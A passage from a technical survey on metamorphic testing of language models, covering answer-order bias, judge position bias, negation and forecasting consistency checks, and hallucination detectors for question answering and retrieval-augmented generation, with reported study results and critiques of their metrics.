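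4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant must say whether a complaint asks for a refund. When option A is "yes" and option B is "no", it assigns 60% to A and 40% to B. After a swap, it assigns 73% to A and 27% to B. It chooses A both times, so its answer changes from "yes" to "no". Averaging the logarithms of each letter's two probabilities and normalizing gives a prior of about 67% for A and 33% for B. Dividing the original probabilities by these priors gives 0.9 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no". Dividing the swapped probabilities gives 0.8 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no" in both orders.

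With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 15% more runs than asking each question once. But it applies one average prior to every question, and it needs probabilities, which some commercial services don't return. For GPT-3.5, the researchers had to sample 100 answers instead. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that reordering is the only workable remedy when a service returns just text.

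PriDe also does little to make models satisfy the metamorphic relation. Ok and colleagues tested it on questions with four or ten options. It reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but only 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, while 2.7% started to flip.

A preference for letters has two components, how often answers flip and where the flipped answers land. For example, one model might flip on 40% of four-option questions and answer A in 35% of the runs on those questions, while another flips on only 10% but answers A in 65% of the runs on them. Over a full set of rotations, each letter is the answer in exactly a quarter of the runs on the stable questions. Both models therefore answer A 29% of the time, and counting letters can't distinguish them. PriDe mainly changes where the flipped answers land, so a tester who wants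 to know whether it has made a model more consistent has to count flips.

### Averaging over orders

A more direct remedy is to ask the question with its options in several orders, average the probability of each option's content across those orders, and choose the option with the highest average. If the service returns only text, one can take a majority vote over the options' contents instead. With four options, each question takes four runs to cover the rotations or 24 to cover every order.

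A version that needs fewer queries asks each question twice, with the options in their given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content. In Ok and colleagues' tests, this removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by more, 6.2 points, because about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping had settled on a wrong option. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it doesn't cancel a model's preference for A and D over B and C.

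Averaging can make the metamorphic test useless as a check on the result. If the system always votes over the same four rotations and breaks ties by content, it gives the same answer whichever order the user submits, so its violation rate is zero even if every answer is wrong.

A model can also satisfy the relation without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models only the answer options from legal questions and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Average scores stayed within about two percentage points of those for the original order, so the models' success came from recognisable wording in the options, which reordering does not remove.

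### Newer models

Ok and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, using four rotations of the answer options and asking for a one-letter reply. They ran the original order twice, which gives the baseline a reordering test needs. The last two columns of the table compare pairs of runs, while the flip rate counts any change over four runs.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Same order, run twice | Two different orders |
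|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Most of the disagreement behind Luna's high flip rate also appears when the order stays the same. The difference between the last two columns was statistically clear only for Luna. Order may still affect Sol and Terra, because a reordering that moved 10 percentage points of probability from one option to another would add only about 1 point of disagreement.

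*Maya a1* (2026) also found low flip rates. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model flipped on 0.9% of 106 sentiment questions, 2.4% of 82 hardware questions and none of 58 support tickets. These sets are small, and they are easy for the model, which averaged at least 96.6% on each. Even with no flips on 58 support tickets, the true rate could still be about 5%.

In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested 60 models on sample exams for professional software testers. Only GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30 exams, so Ul Haq and Cabot used these two for metamorphic tests. They chose up to 87 questions that each model had answered correctly and applied six metamorphic relations to them. A certified tester checked that the changes preserved the meaning.

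Swapping the options led to four wrong answers for GPT-5 and five for Gemini, or roughly one in twenty. Some of these may be random variation. A model that answers a question correctly four times in five may get it right in the first round and wrong in the second, and because the test used only questions answered correctly in the first round, no changes from wrong to right could offset this. GPT-5 had more trouble when irrelevant options replaced all the original ones and the correct choice became "none of the above", getting 12 questions wrong to Gemini's 8.

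Average results can hide changes in individual answers that matter in practice. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a social-bias test in which the model could choose "unknown" instead of making an assumption about someone. The model abstained in 92.6% of cases when "unknown" came first and in about 95% when it came second or third. Testing in a single order would have misstated the average abstention rate by only 0.21 points, but the model switched between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of questions when the options moved.

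### Two answers in front of a judge

A model judge that picks the better of two answers is answering a two-option question. Swapping the answers must swap the verdict, so "the first is better" becomes "the second is better", while a tie stays a tie. Early studies cited in the PriDe paper found that GPT-4 tended to favour the answer shown first. It was unclear whether this bias came from the answer's position or its label, "Assistant 1".

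Later audits, which Ok and colleagues review, found that verdicts change more often when the two answers are close in quality. The preferred position can also reverse from one task to another, so a correction estimated on summaries may increase the bias on code. A tester needs to know both how often a verdict changes and which position benefits, and these audits report both. Suppose swapping the answers leaves the winner unchanged in 80% of pairs. If the judge picks the first answer both times in the other 20%, the first answer wins 60% of all verdicts. If the judge instead favours the first position in half of those pairs and the second in the other half, each position wins 50% and the judge looks unbiased, though it is just as inconsistent.

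The danger is greatest when the order is tied to what the team wants to learn. If a team always shows the judge the old version's answer first, any preference for the first position favours the old version. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, but the team can then accept a verdict only if the same answer wins both times, and treat the rest as ties. A comparator that decides whether two outputs agree should give the same verdict in both orders. *Judge's Verdict* averages the comparator's two scores, which hides any disagreement between them, so it is worth keeping both.

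### Worked examples and premises

Many prompts contain a few solved examples before the question. In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that changing only the order of the examples could reduce the accuracy of the models of that time from high to nearly that of guessing. Examples can also change how a model responds to the order of the options. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-30B avoided the letter C without examples and favoured it with five. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that adding examples did not reliably reduce sensitivity to the order of the options.

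This test changes part of the prompt, which an ordinary metamorphic test holds fixed. If the shop's prompt always lists the same examples in the same order, no customer's request will be processed with a different one, and developers learn from a violation only that their accuracy depends on a lucky arrangement. The risk is more immediate if the application picks the most similar past cases as examples for each request, because their order can then vary between customers. Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 ways, so the tester has to sample them. It makes sense to add a few extreme arrangements, such as one with all the refund cases at the end, since a random sample would seldom include them.

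For premises, the relation can be exact, because the order of statements joined by "and" does not affect what follows from them. "Damaged goods qualify for a refund" and "The kettle arrived damaged" support the same conclusion in either order. In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that models nevertheless solved fewer problems when the premises were not in the order the solution used them.

One likely reason is that most language models process text from left to right and can use only the earlier text when processing each word. Ok and colleagues placed reading passages before the question and options so that the model could use the passage when it processed the options. The findings on examples and premises concern older models.

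### When the order carries meaning

The relation doesn't apply if shuffling changes what the text says. Such cases are common in exams and customer messages, but the tester can often repair them:

| Text | Effect of shuffling | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "All of the above" | Different options are now "above" | Keep it last, or write "all of these options" |
| "Both A and C" | The letters refer to other contents | Write out the two contents |
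| "She opened the parcel. Then she rang the shop." | The events happen in a different order | Give each sentence its own time |
| "The kettle came on Tuesday. It was cracked." | "It" comes before the thing it refers to | Repeat "the kettle" |
| "If two rules conflict, the later one applies" | A different rule applies | None, so discard the case |

If "all of the above" always stays last, the test can't show whether the model would choose it in another position. The orders are also no longer balanced, so the letter counts can be uneven even if no answer flips. The flip rate is still valid for the orders the tester ran.

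A simple program can find some text that depends on order by searching for words such as "above", "former" and "then", and for letters that refer to other options. It will miss sequences without such words. For example, "The shop replaced the lid. The new lid leaked." describes two events in order, and only a reader who understands the message can tell that the sentences can't be swapped.

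## Negation and other logical relations

Reordering tests require the answer to stay the same, but other relations require it to change. If a shop's AI assistant classifies "I want a refund" as a refund request, its answer should change for "I don't want a refund".

### When negation should flip the answer

A statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If a system labels "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" true, it must label "The parcel did not arrive on Tuesday" false, and vice versa. The edit has to negate the whole statement. The negation of "All the cups are cracked" is "Not all the cups are cracked". "None of the cups are cracked" isn't the negation, because both it and the original are false if two of six cups are cracked.

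Natural language inference has a third label, "neutral", which shouldn't flip. The table uses the premise "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid."

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Negated hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lid was damaged | entailment | The lid was not damaged | contradiction |
| The lid was intact | contradiction | The lid was not intact | entailment |
| The courier dropped the kettle | neutral | The courier did not drop the kettle | neutral |

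To apply this rule, the comparator swaps "entailment" and "contradiction" in the system's first answer, leaves "neutral" unchanged, and checks whether the result matches the second answer.

Negating the premise has a less predictable effect. "The man is playing a guitar" entails "The man is playing an instrument", but "The man is not playing a guitar" neither entails nor contradicts it. Negating both sentences may leave the relation between them unchanged. "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is awake", and their negations also contradict each other.

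In the LLMORPH study, Cho and colleagues applied a negation relation to all four tasks, and 27% of the relation's 19,997 groups violated it, compared with 18% for the average relation. The negation relation requires only that the two outputs differ, so a system that correctly answers "neutral" twice would violate it. Cho and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such cases, so the 27% may include false alarms.

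For newer models, the closest measurement is LGMT's test on logic puzzles. Its rewrites should have left the answers unchanged, so it doesn't measure how often these models fail to change an answer when it should change.

Antonyms are weaker than negation. "The tea was hot" and "The tea was cold" can't both be true, but both are false if the tea was lukewarm. So the tester can require the answer to change from true to false, but not from false to true. Pairs with nothing in between, such as "alive" and "dead", work in both directions. LLMORPH's antonym relation also had a violation rate of 27%. Some detectors of invented facts replace words with antonyms in a system's answer instead of its input.

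### Stronger wording and worse records

Emphasis should make a sentiment score more extreme. In LLMORPH, the violation rate was 13% for replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark, 14% for adding emphasising adverbs and 21% for putting nouns and adjectives in capitals. A score already at the top of the scale can't rise, and a neutral sentence has no sentiment to strengthen. A safer test leaves out neutral texts and requires only that the score not become weaker.

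Some changes to an input should also move a decision in only one direction, if at all. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. They then changed each suspect's criminal record in ten ways, making it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but approved it after the record got worse. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if lawyers would disagree about which.

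### Swapping and chaining relations

When LLMORPH swapped the two sides of an asymmetric relation, such as parent and child, the violation rate was 80% over 2,165 groups. For symmetric relations, such as siblings, the published rate was 6%.

A model that ignores the order of the names would produce this pattern. It would answer "parent" both times, which violates the asymmetric relation, and "sibling" both times, which satisfies the symmetric one. A comparator that recognises repeated words more easily than opposite relations would also produce it. For example, it might not accept "employer" and "works for" as opposites. The model can also give two correct answers that don't correspond, such as that David Bowie sang "Space Oddity" and that he wrote it.

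The 80% therefore probably includes both real faults and comparator errors. Yes/no questions would separate the two better, because the comparator would only have to match single words. For example, if a system outputs that Anna is Ben's parent, it should answer "yes" to "Is Ben Anna's child?" and "no" to "Is Ben Anna's parent?"

Transitivity links three answers. If one sentence entails a second and the second entails a third, the first must entail the third. LLMORPH's version only forbids the label "contradiction" for the first and third sentences, and it is one of two LLMORPH relations with a violation rate of 0%. Requiring "entailment" would be equally valid and a stronger test. The tester has to choose transitive relations, such as "is located in". Similarity isn't transitive, because small differences can add up.

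### Probabilities that contradict each other

The probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation should also add up to 1. Suppose it gives them 0.70 and 0.45, which add up to 1.15. We can treat each probability as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader could then sell the model both tickets for 1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader pays back 1 and keeps 0.15 whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

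The sum also implies that, whatever the event's true probability, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 0.15, so at least one forecast is off by 0.075 or more. But probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 would pass the test even if the event were almost impossible.

Fluri and colleagues used such checks because nobody can yet know the right answer to a question about 2035. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants, repeating each several times and using the median answer. They scored violations of each check from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

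| Check | Questions | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 questions with their negations | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 questions with three paraphrases each | Largest gap between two answers | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, each forecast for five years | How far the forecasts depart from the required order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
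| Bayes' rule | 51 pairs of events | Square root of the gap between two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions are about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. For Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because each is the probability that A and B both happen.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks such as Bayes' rule may keep exposing failures as models improve. But GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule may come partly from the scoring. The score takes a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products scores 0.2, while a negation pair gets that score only if its sum differs from 1 by 0.20. The forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45 sum to 1.15, so they would not count as a strong violation. The violation rates for different checks therefore aren't comparable.

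The researchers asked exactly the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A team that tunes a system to satisfy one relation should therefore test it on others.

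### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

Consistency would be more useful if it could identify accurate forecasters before the outcomes were known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions whose outcomes they knew but the models had not seen in training. They took 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model generated from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into groups of logically related questions, and another model call rejected groups with faulty logic. Most forecasters answered 500 groups for each of ten checks.

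Their main metric is also a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market where prices move as the trader bets. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This gives about 0.024 for forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45, less than the 0.15 from fixed prices. A group fails if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, just as 0.50 and 0.60 do, but they score about 0.057.

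The table shows five of the ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The correlations are between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. In each cell, the first figure is for the forecasting sites and the second is for the news questions.

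| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum or 1 | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
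| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The consequence check fails less often partly because it is an inequality, which many inconsistent forecasts satisfy by chance. Results on the conditional check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. The correlation for negation changed sign between the two sets, so a low rate of negation violations is poor evidence of good forecasting.

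Over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for the forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions. A second metric, which measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistent ones, gave 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. So some of the link probably exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a limited range of models, all from 2024 or earlier.

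Paleka and colleagues found that making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Their program prompts GPT-4o-mini with related questions and adjusts the answers to make them more consistent. This reduced violations of the relations used in the adjustment, but didn't reliably reduce violations of other relations. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks without any knowledge of the events.

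### Deriving questions from known facts

To catch errors that a model repeats consistently, a tester needs an outside source of facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, used Wikidata, a public knowledge base, to generate questions with known answers. Their tool works as follows:

1. It collects facts, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them. The researchers gathered about 1.6 million.
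2. It derives new facts with five kinds of logical rule: negation, symmetry, inverse, transitivity and combinations of these. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan.
3. It puts the derived facts into question templates. It also makes opposite versions, so "Do these diseases share symptoms?" should get "yes" and "Do they have totally different symptoms?" should get "no".
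4. The model answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and lists the facts it used.
5. The tool extracts the entities and relations from that explanation and compares them with the known facts.

The last step can catch a correct answer supported by false reasons. A small Llama 2 model was asked whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. It answered "yes", which was correct because both served in the First World War. But its reasons included the claim that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya.

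The comparison can also raise false alarms. It divides the number of entities that the explanation and the known facts share by the number of distinct entities in the two combined, and does the same for relations. A result below 0.8 counts as a hallucination. If the known facts contain three entities and a correct explanation mentions those three and one more, the result is 3/4, or 0.75, so the tool wrongly reports a hallucination. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of reported hallucinations are real, but they based this estimate on 270 cases that they also used to choose the threshold.

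Reported hallucination rates for six models on 7,200 questions ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8%. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning and about 40% from false facts, with some overlap. "I don't know" counts as correct, so a model that always declined to answer would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

Li and colleagues call Drowzee metamorphic testing, but unlike the other tests here, it uses its knowledge base as a test oracle. Its rules relate one fact to another, and it checks each answer without asking the model a source question. It can therefore catch a false belief that the model holds consistently, but it depends on the knowledge base being complete and up to date.

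*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) added questions about time. The tool writes each question as a formula in metric temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "within 40 years" or "throughout the next decade". It then calculates the years for which the answer is "yes". The Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901, so for anyone asking between 1797 and 1901, it was under way or would begin within 40 years. A question set in 1800 should get "yes" and one set in 1790 should get "no". The tester can therefore choose years that give a balanced mix of the two answers.

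In one failure, Claude 3.5 correctly said that the television series *Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, but concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003. The question awkwardly asked whether the series "finally" aired in that period, but the conclusion is wrong however the question is read.

Across nine models, the reported hallucination rates were 16.7% to 39.2% for questions about time and 24.7% to 59.8% for the others. These ranges don't support the claim by Li and colleagues that models are particularly prone to errors about time, but they don't refute it either, because the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. The 2025 version also treats a statement as false if the knowledge base doesn't contain it. For example, if Wikidata lacks one of an author's prizes, the expected answer is wrong, and a model's correct answer is counted as an error.

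## Question answering and retrieval-augmented generation

Drowzee needs a knowledge base to check a model's answers, and many subjects have none. Without one, a tester can ask the model whether its answer is true. If the application gave the model documents to answer from, the tester can also compare the answer with them.

### Asking a model about its own answer

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built MetaQA to detect hallucinations, by which they mean fluent answers that contradict established facts. It works in four steps:

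1. The model answers a question in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. The model writes several claims with the same meaning as the answer and several with the opposite meaning, such as "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan."
3. In separate requests, the model judges whether each claim is true and replies "yes", "no" or "not sure".
4. MetaQA gives 1 point for each reply that conflicts with the original answer (a "no" to the same meaning or a "yes" to the opposite), half a point for "not sure" and 0 for the rest. If the average is at least 0.5, it reports a hallucination.

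MetaQA builds its follow-up inputs from the model's first output, as the 1998 shortest-path check did with a point on the returned path. Including opposite claims guards against a model that tends to agree. A model that always replied "yes" would score 0 on every claim with the same meaning and 1 on every opposite claim. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 0.5 whatever the answer, so MetaQA would flag every answer rather than pass them all.

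Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which relies on repeated sampling and so fails when a model keeps giving the same false answer. In one example, a model said that humans typically use about 10% of their brains. The repeated answers mostly agreed, so SelfCheckGPT gave a hallucination score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave a score of 0.75 because the model rejected rewordings of its own answer and accepted most of the opposite claims.

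One rewrite in the same example, that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, was meant to contradict the original answer but restated it. The model correctly rejected this claim, and MetaQA counted the rejection as evidence that the original answer was true. Yang and colleagues note that such double negations can cause both false alarms and missed errors.

The evaluation tested four models on 1,582 questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 610 from HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts, and 155 from FreshQA, which asks about current knowledge. The table gives averages over the three sets. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

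| Model | MetaQA: precision | MetaQA: recall | MetaQA: F1 | SelfCheckGPT: precision | SelfCheckGPT: recall | SelfCheckGPT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.654 | 0.377 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.427 | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.229 |

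The abstract gives slightly different F1 scores for Mistral, 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. It also claims higher precision for MetaQA on all four models, but SelfCheckGPT was more precise on GPT-3.5. Llama's published precision and recall on HotpotQA imply an F1 of 0.38, but the reported F1 is 0.567. Even with the lower figure, MetaQA has a higher F1 than SelfCheckGPT on every model.

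MetaQA's lead in F1 over SelfCheckGPT was largest on TruthfulQA for all four models. With GPT-3.5, MetaQA scored 0.556 and SelfCheckGPT 0.185 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.717 and 0.695 on HotpotQA. This fits the explanation that judging reworded claims exposes misconceptions that a model repeats when it answers the same question again.

The comparison may still be unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues set the temperature of every model to 0.1, although SelfCheckGPT had worked best at 0.5 in their preliminary tests. If SelfCheckGPT also ran at 0.1, its samples would have varied less than at 0.5, and it would have missed more hallucinations.

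F1 can also make a detector look more useful than it is. On HotpotQA, 51% of Mistral's answers were false, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.68, above MetaQA's 0.50. MetaQA's precision on that set was 0.735, which is better than chance, but it found only 38% of the false answers. Even on GPT-4o, it missed about half of the false answers, and it cannot detect a falsehood that the model affirms in every wording. On GPT-3.5, MetaQA used about 16 times as many tokens as a plain answer, and SelfCheckGPT used about 18 times as many.

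### Checking claims against retrieved text

Many applications have a language model answer from supplied documents rather than from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application divides its documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a user asks a question, a retriever selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A language model, called the generator, then answers from those passages. A shop's AI assistant can therefore use the current returns policy even if that policy wasn't in the model's training data.

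*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA to retrieval-augmented generation. It splits an answer into claims that each state a single fact, writes synonymous and opposite variants of each claim, and has a language model check the variants against the retrieved passages. It scores the variants as MetaQA does, but averages the scores separately for each claim.

Suppose the retrieved policy says that customers can return faulty goods within 60 days and must pay postage. The assistant replies that the customer has 60 days, postage is free and a replacement will arrive in two days.

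| Claim | Synonymous variants | Opposite variants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has 60 days | yes | no | 0 |
| Postage is free | no | yes | 1 |
| A replacement will arrive in two days | not sure | not sure | 0.5 |

The score for the whole answer is the highest claim score, in this case 1. The average would be 0.5, and it would fall further if the assistant added more true claims. Because each claim has a score, the application can highlight the text about free postage instead of rejecting the whole reply.

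Taking the highest score makes long answers more likely to raise a false alarm. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, independently of each other, it will flag about 40% of sound answers that contain ten claims.

A claim that the passages never mention should score exactly 0.5, which is also the default threshold. Sok and colleagues write in one place that the score must exceed the threshold for an answer to be flagged, and in another that it only has to reach it. If the score must exceed the threshold, the invented delivery time would pass. Setting the threshold below 0.5 should catch unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones.

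Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG, a hallucination detector, on 67 answers drawn from 23 internal company documents, with three retrieved passages per question. Human annotators labelled 31 of the answers as hallucinated. The researchers conclude that MetaRAG detects hallucinations reliably, but the set is too small to measure its reliability precisely. A detector that found 28 of the 31 would have a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 74% to 98%. The data are also confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test.

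*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes RT4CHART, a newer tool that also splits answers into claims and checks them against the retrieved text. Tools of this kind treat the retrieved text as true and complete, so if the retriever finds last year's returns policy, an answer faithful to it will pass.

### Telling a retrieval fault from a generation fault

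Testing the retriever requires relations about which passages it selects. The table lists some relations for each part of the system, with the 60-day returns policy as the supporting passage.

| Part | Change | What the relation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Paraphrase the question | The policy is still among the retrieved passages |
| Retriever | Add an irrelevant document to the collection | The policy is still among the retrieved passages |
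| Generator | Add an irrelevant passage to the retrieved ones | The answer stays the same |
| Generator | Shuffle the retrieved passages | The answer stays the same |
| Generator | Remove the only supporting passage | The answer becomes "not found" |
| Generator | Change 60 days to 45 days in every passage | The answer becomes 45 days |

After a document is added, requiring the retriever to return an identical list would be too strict, because the new document may reasonably replace a passage that contributed nothing to the answer. Shuffling the retrieved passages is an unsuitable test when the prompt says the newest policy comes first.

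Removing a passage should not change the answer if another document contains the same fact. The model may also have learned the fact during training, and whether it may then answer from memory depends on the application. A shop, for example, would normally want its assistant to follow the shop's own documents.

An end-to-end test can't always show which part of a retrieval-augmented system caused a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a faulty kettle, and the assistant correctly answers "60 days". The shop then adds a page offering kettle owners 30 days of free recipes. The page is irrelevant to the question, but the assistant now answers "30 days".

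The retriever may have selected the recipe page in place of the returns policy, so the generator never received the right number. Or the retriever may have selected both pages, and the generator picked the wrong number. The customer sees the same wrong answer in either case, but two narrower tests distinguish the causes:

| Test | If the retriever dropped the policy | If the generator picked the wrong number |
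|---|---|---|
| Add the recipe page to the collection and check that the retriever still selects the policy | Violated | Satisfied |
| Keep the original retrieved passages, add the recipe page to them directly and check that the answer is still "60 days" | Satisfied | Violated |

If both tests fail, both the retriever and the generator need work. The removal relation is also worth running when only the retriever fails. If the returns policy is missing from the retrieved passages, the generator should report that it is missing rather than take a number from a page about recipes. If the generator fails this test, fixing only the retriever would hide the problem until another passage went missing.

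### When similar wording outweighs meaning

Similar wording can mislead a retriever that compares embeddings, just as it can mislead a comparator. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MeTMaP*, tested this with triplets of sentences. Each triplet has a base sentence, a positive sentence with the same meaning in different words, and a negative sentence with a different meaning in almost the same words. The relation requires the base vector to be closer to the positive one:

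d(base, positive) < d(base, negative)

In the base sentence of one triplet, Carl borrows a book from Richard but finds it unreadable. In the positive sentence, Carl can't make sense of the book he borrowed from Richard. The negative sentence changes only the base sentence's last word, so that the book is unreadable to Richard instead.

Wang and colleagues tested embedding models on triplets made up of a base, a positive and a negative sentence. They derived eight relations from the ways the negative sentence can differ, such as swapped words, a changed number, an added "not" or an error in back-translation. They made 5,000 triplets for each relation, 40,000 in total, and ran them on 203 combinations of 29 embedding models and seven distance measures. The best combination matched the base to the positive sentence in 41.51% of triplets, and 120 combinations did so in less than 20%.

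These results could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the triplets deliberately set wording against meaning. In a control test, Wang and colleagues replaced each negative sentence with one from a different triplet, and 177 of the 203 combinations then scored above 95%. The embeddings separated unrelated sentences well but usually reflected wording more than meaning when the two conflicted. The 41.51% is therefore a poor guide to how often a retriever goes wrong on an ordinary collection, where such close pairs may be rare.

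Three annotators checked 800 of the triplets and found that 86.5% met the requirements for both meaning and sentence structure. Wang and colleagues excluded the ones that failed, but a similar share of the unchecked triplets probably had the same problems. For one of the eight relations, the negative sentence doesn't contradict the base sentence. For example, deleting "in 2012" from a sentence about a player's season leaves a less specific statement that is still true.

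The consequences depend on what the application does with a match. Some applications save money by storing old answers and reusing them for similar questions. If "Can I return a kettle I have used?" matches a stored question about a kettle the customer hasn't used, the customer gets the wrong answer without any model checking it. In RAG, the generator may still answer correctly if the retriever supplies several passages, including the right one.

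Models that read two sentences together did much better on the same triplets. The best, an entailment model, scored 89%. Comparing every question with every passage this way would be slow, but a system can use embeddings to find a short list and then rerank it with such a model. The embedding models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

### Changing the document collection

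A retriever that works today may fail after the documents it searches are reorganised. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested for this by making 11 kinds of change to a RAG system. They applied each change before the system split its documents into passages, which tests the whole system. Where possible, they also applied it to passages already retrieved, which tests only the generator.

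The study used four sets of questions about financial documents and one, RepLiQA, about invented people and places. GPT-5-mini generated the answers from a single retrieved passage. The study kept only questions that the model answered wrongly without the documents and correctly with them in all ten repetitions. The source answer is therefore known to be right, so if the edit and the comparator are sound, a violation of an invariance relation means the follow-up answer is wrong.

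A judge model classified each change by whether it left the necessary evidence intact. If it did, the answer had to stay the same (an invariance relation), and "I cannot answer" counted as a violation. If the change altered the evidence, the answer had to change (a directional relation), and declining to answer was acceptable. A system that always declined would therefore pass the directional relations but fail every invariance relation.

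Kim and colleagues ran 300 questions from each of the five sets, which produced 28,500 follow-up inputs in total. The table gives the range of violation rates across the sets for seven of the changes.

| Change | Made before dividing the documents | Made after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Add a contradictory statement | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
| Split passages in two | 5.0–14.7% | 2.0–9.0% |
| Shift the passage boundaries | 7.3–11.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
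| Add unrelated sentences | 2.9–11.4% | 1.0–9.3% |
| Add typing errors | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |
| Use a different embedding model | 0–13.6% | Not applicable |
| Retrieve three passages instead of one | 2.1–9.3% | Not applicable |

The last two rows change the system's settings instead of its documents, so they are closer to differential testing.

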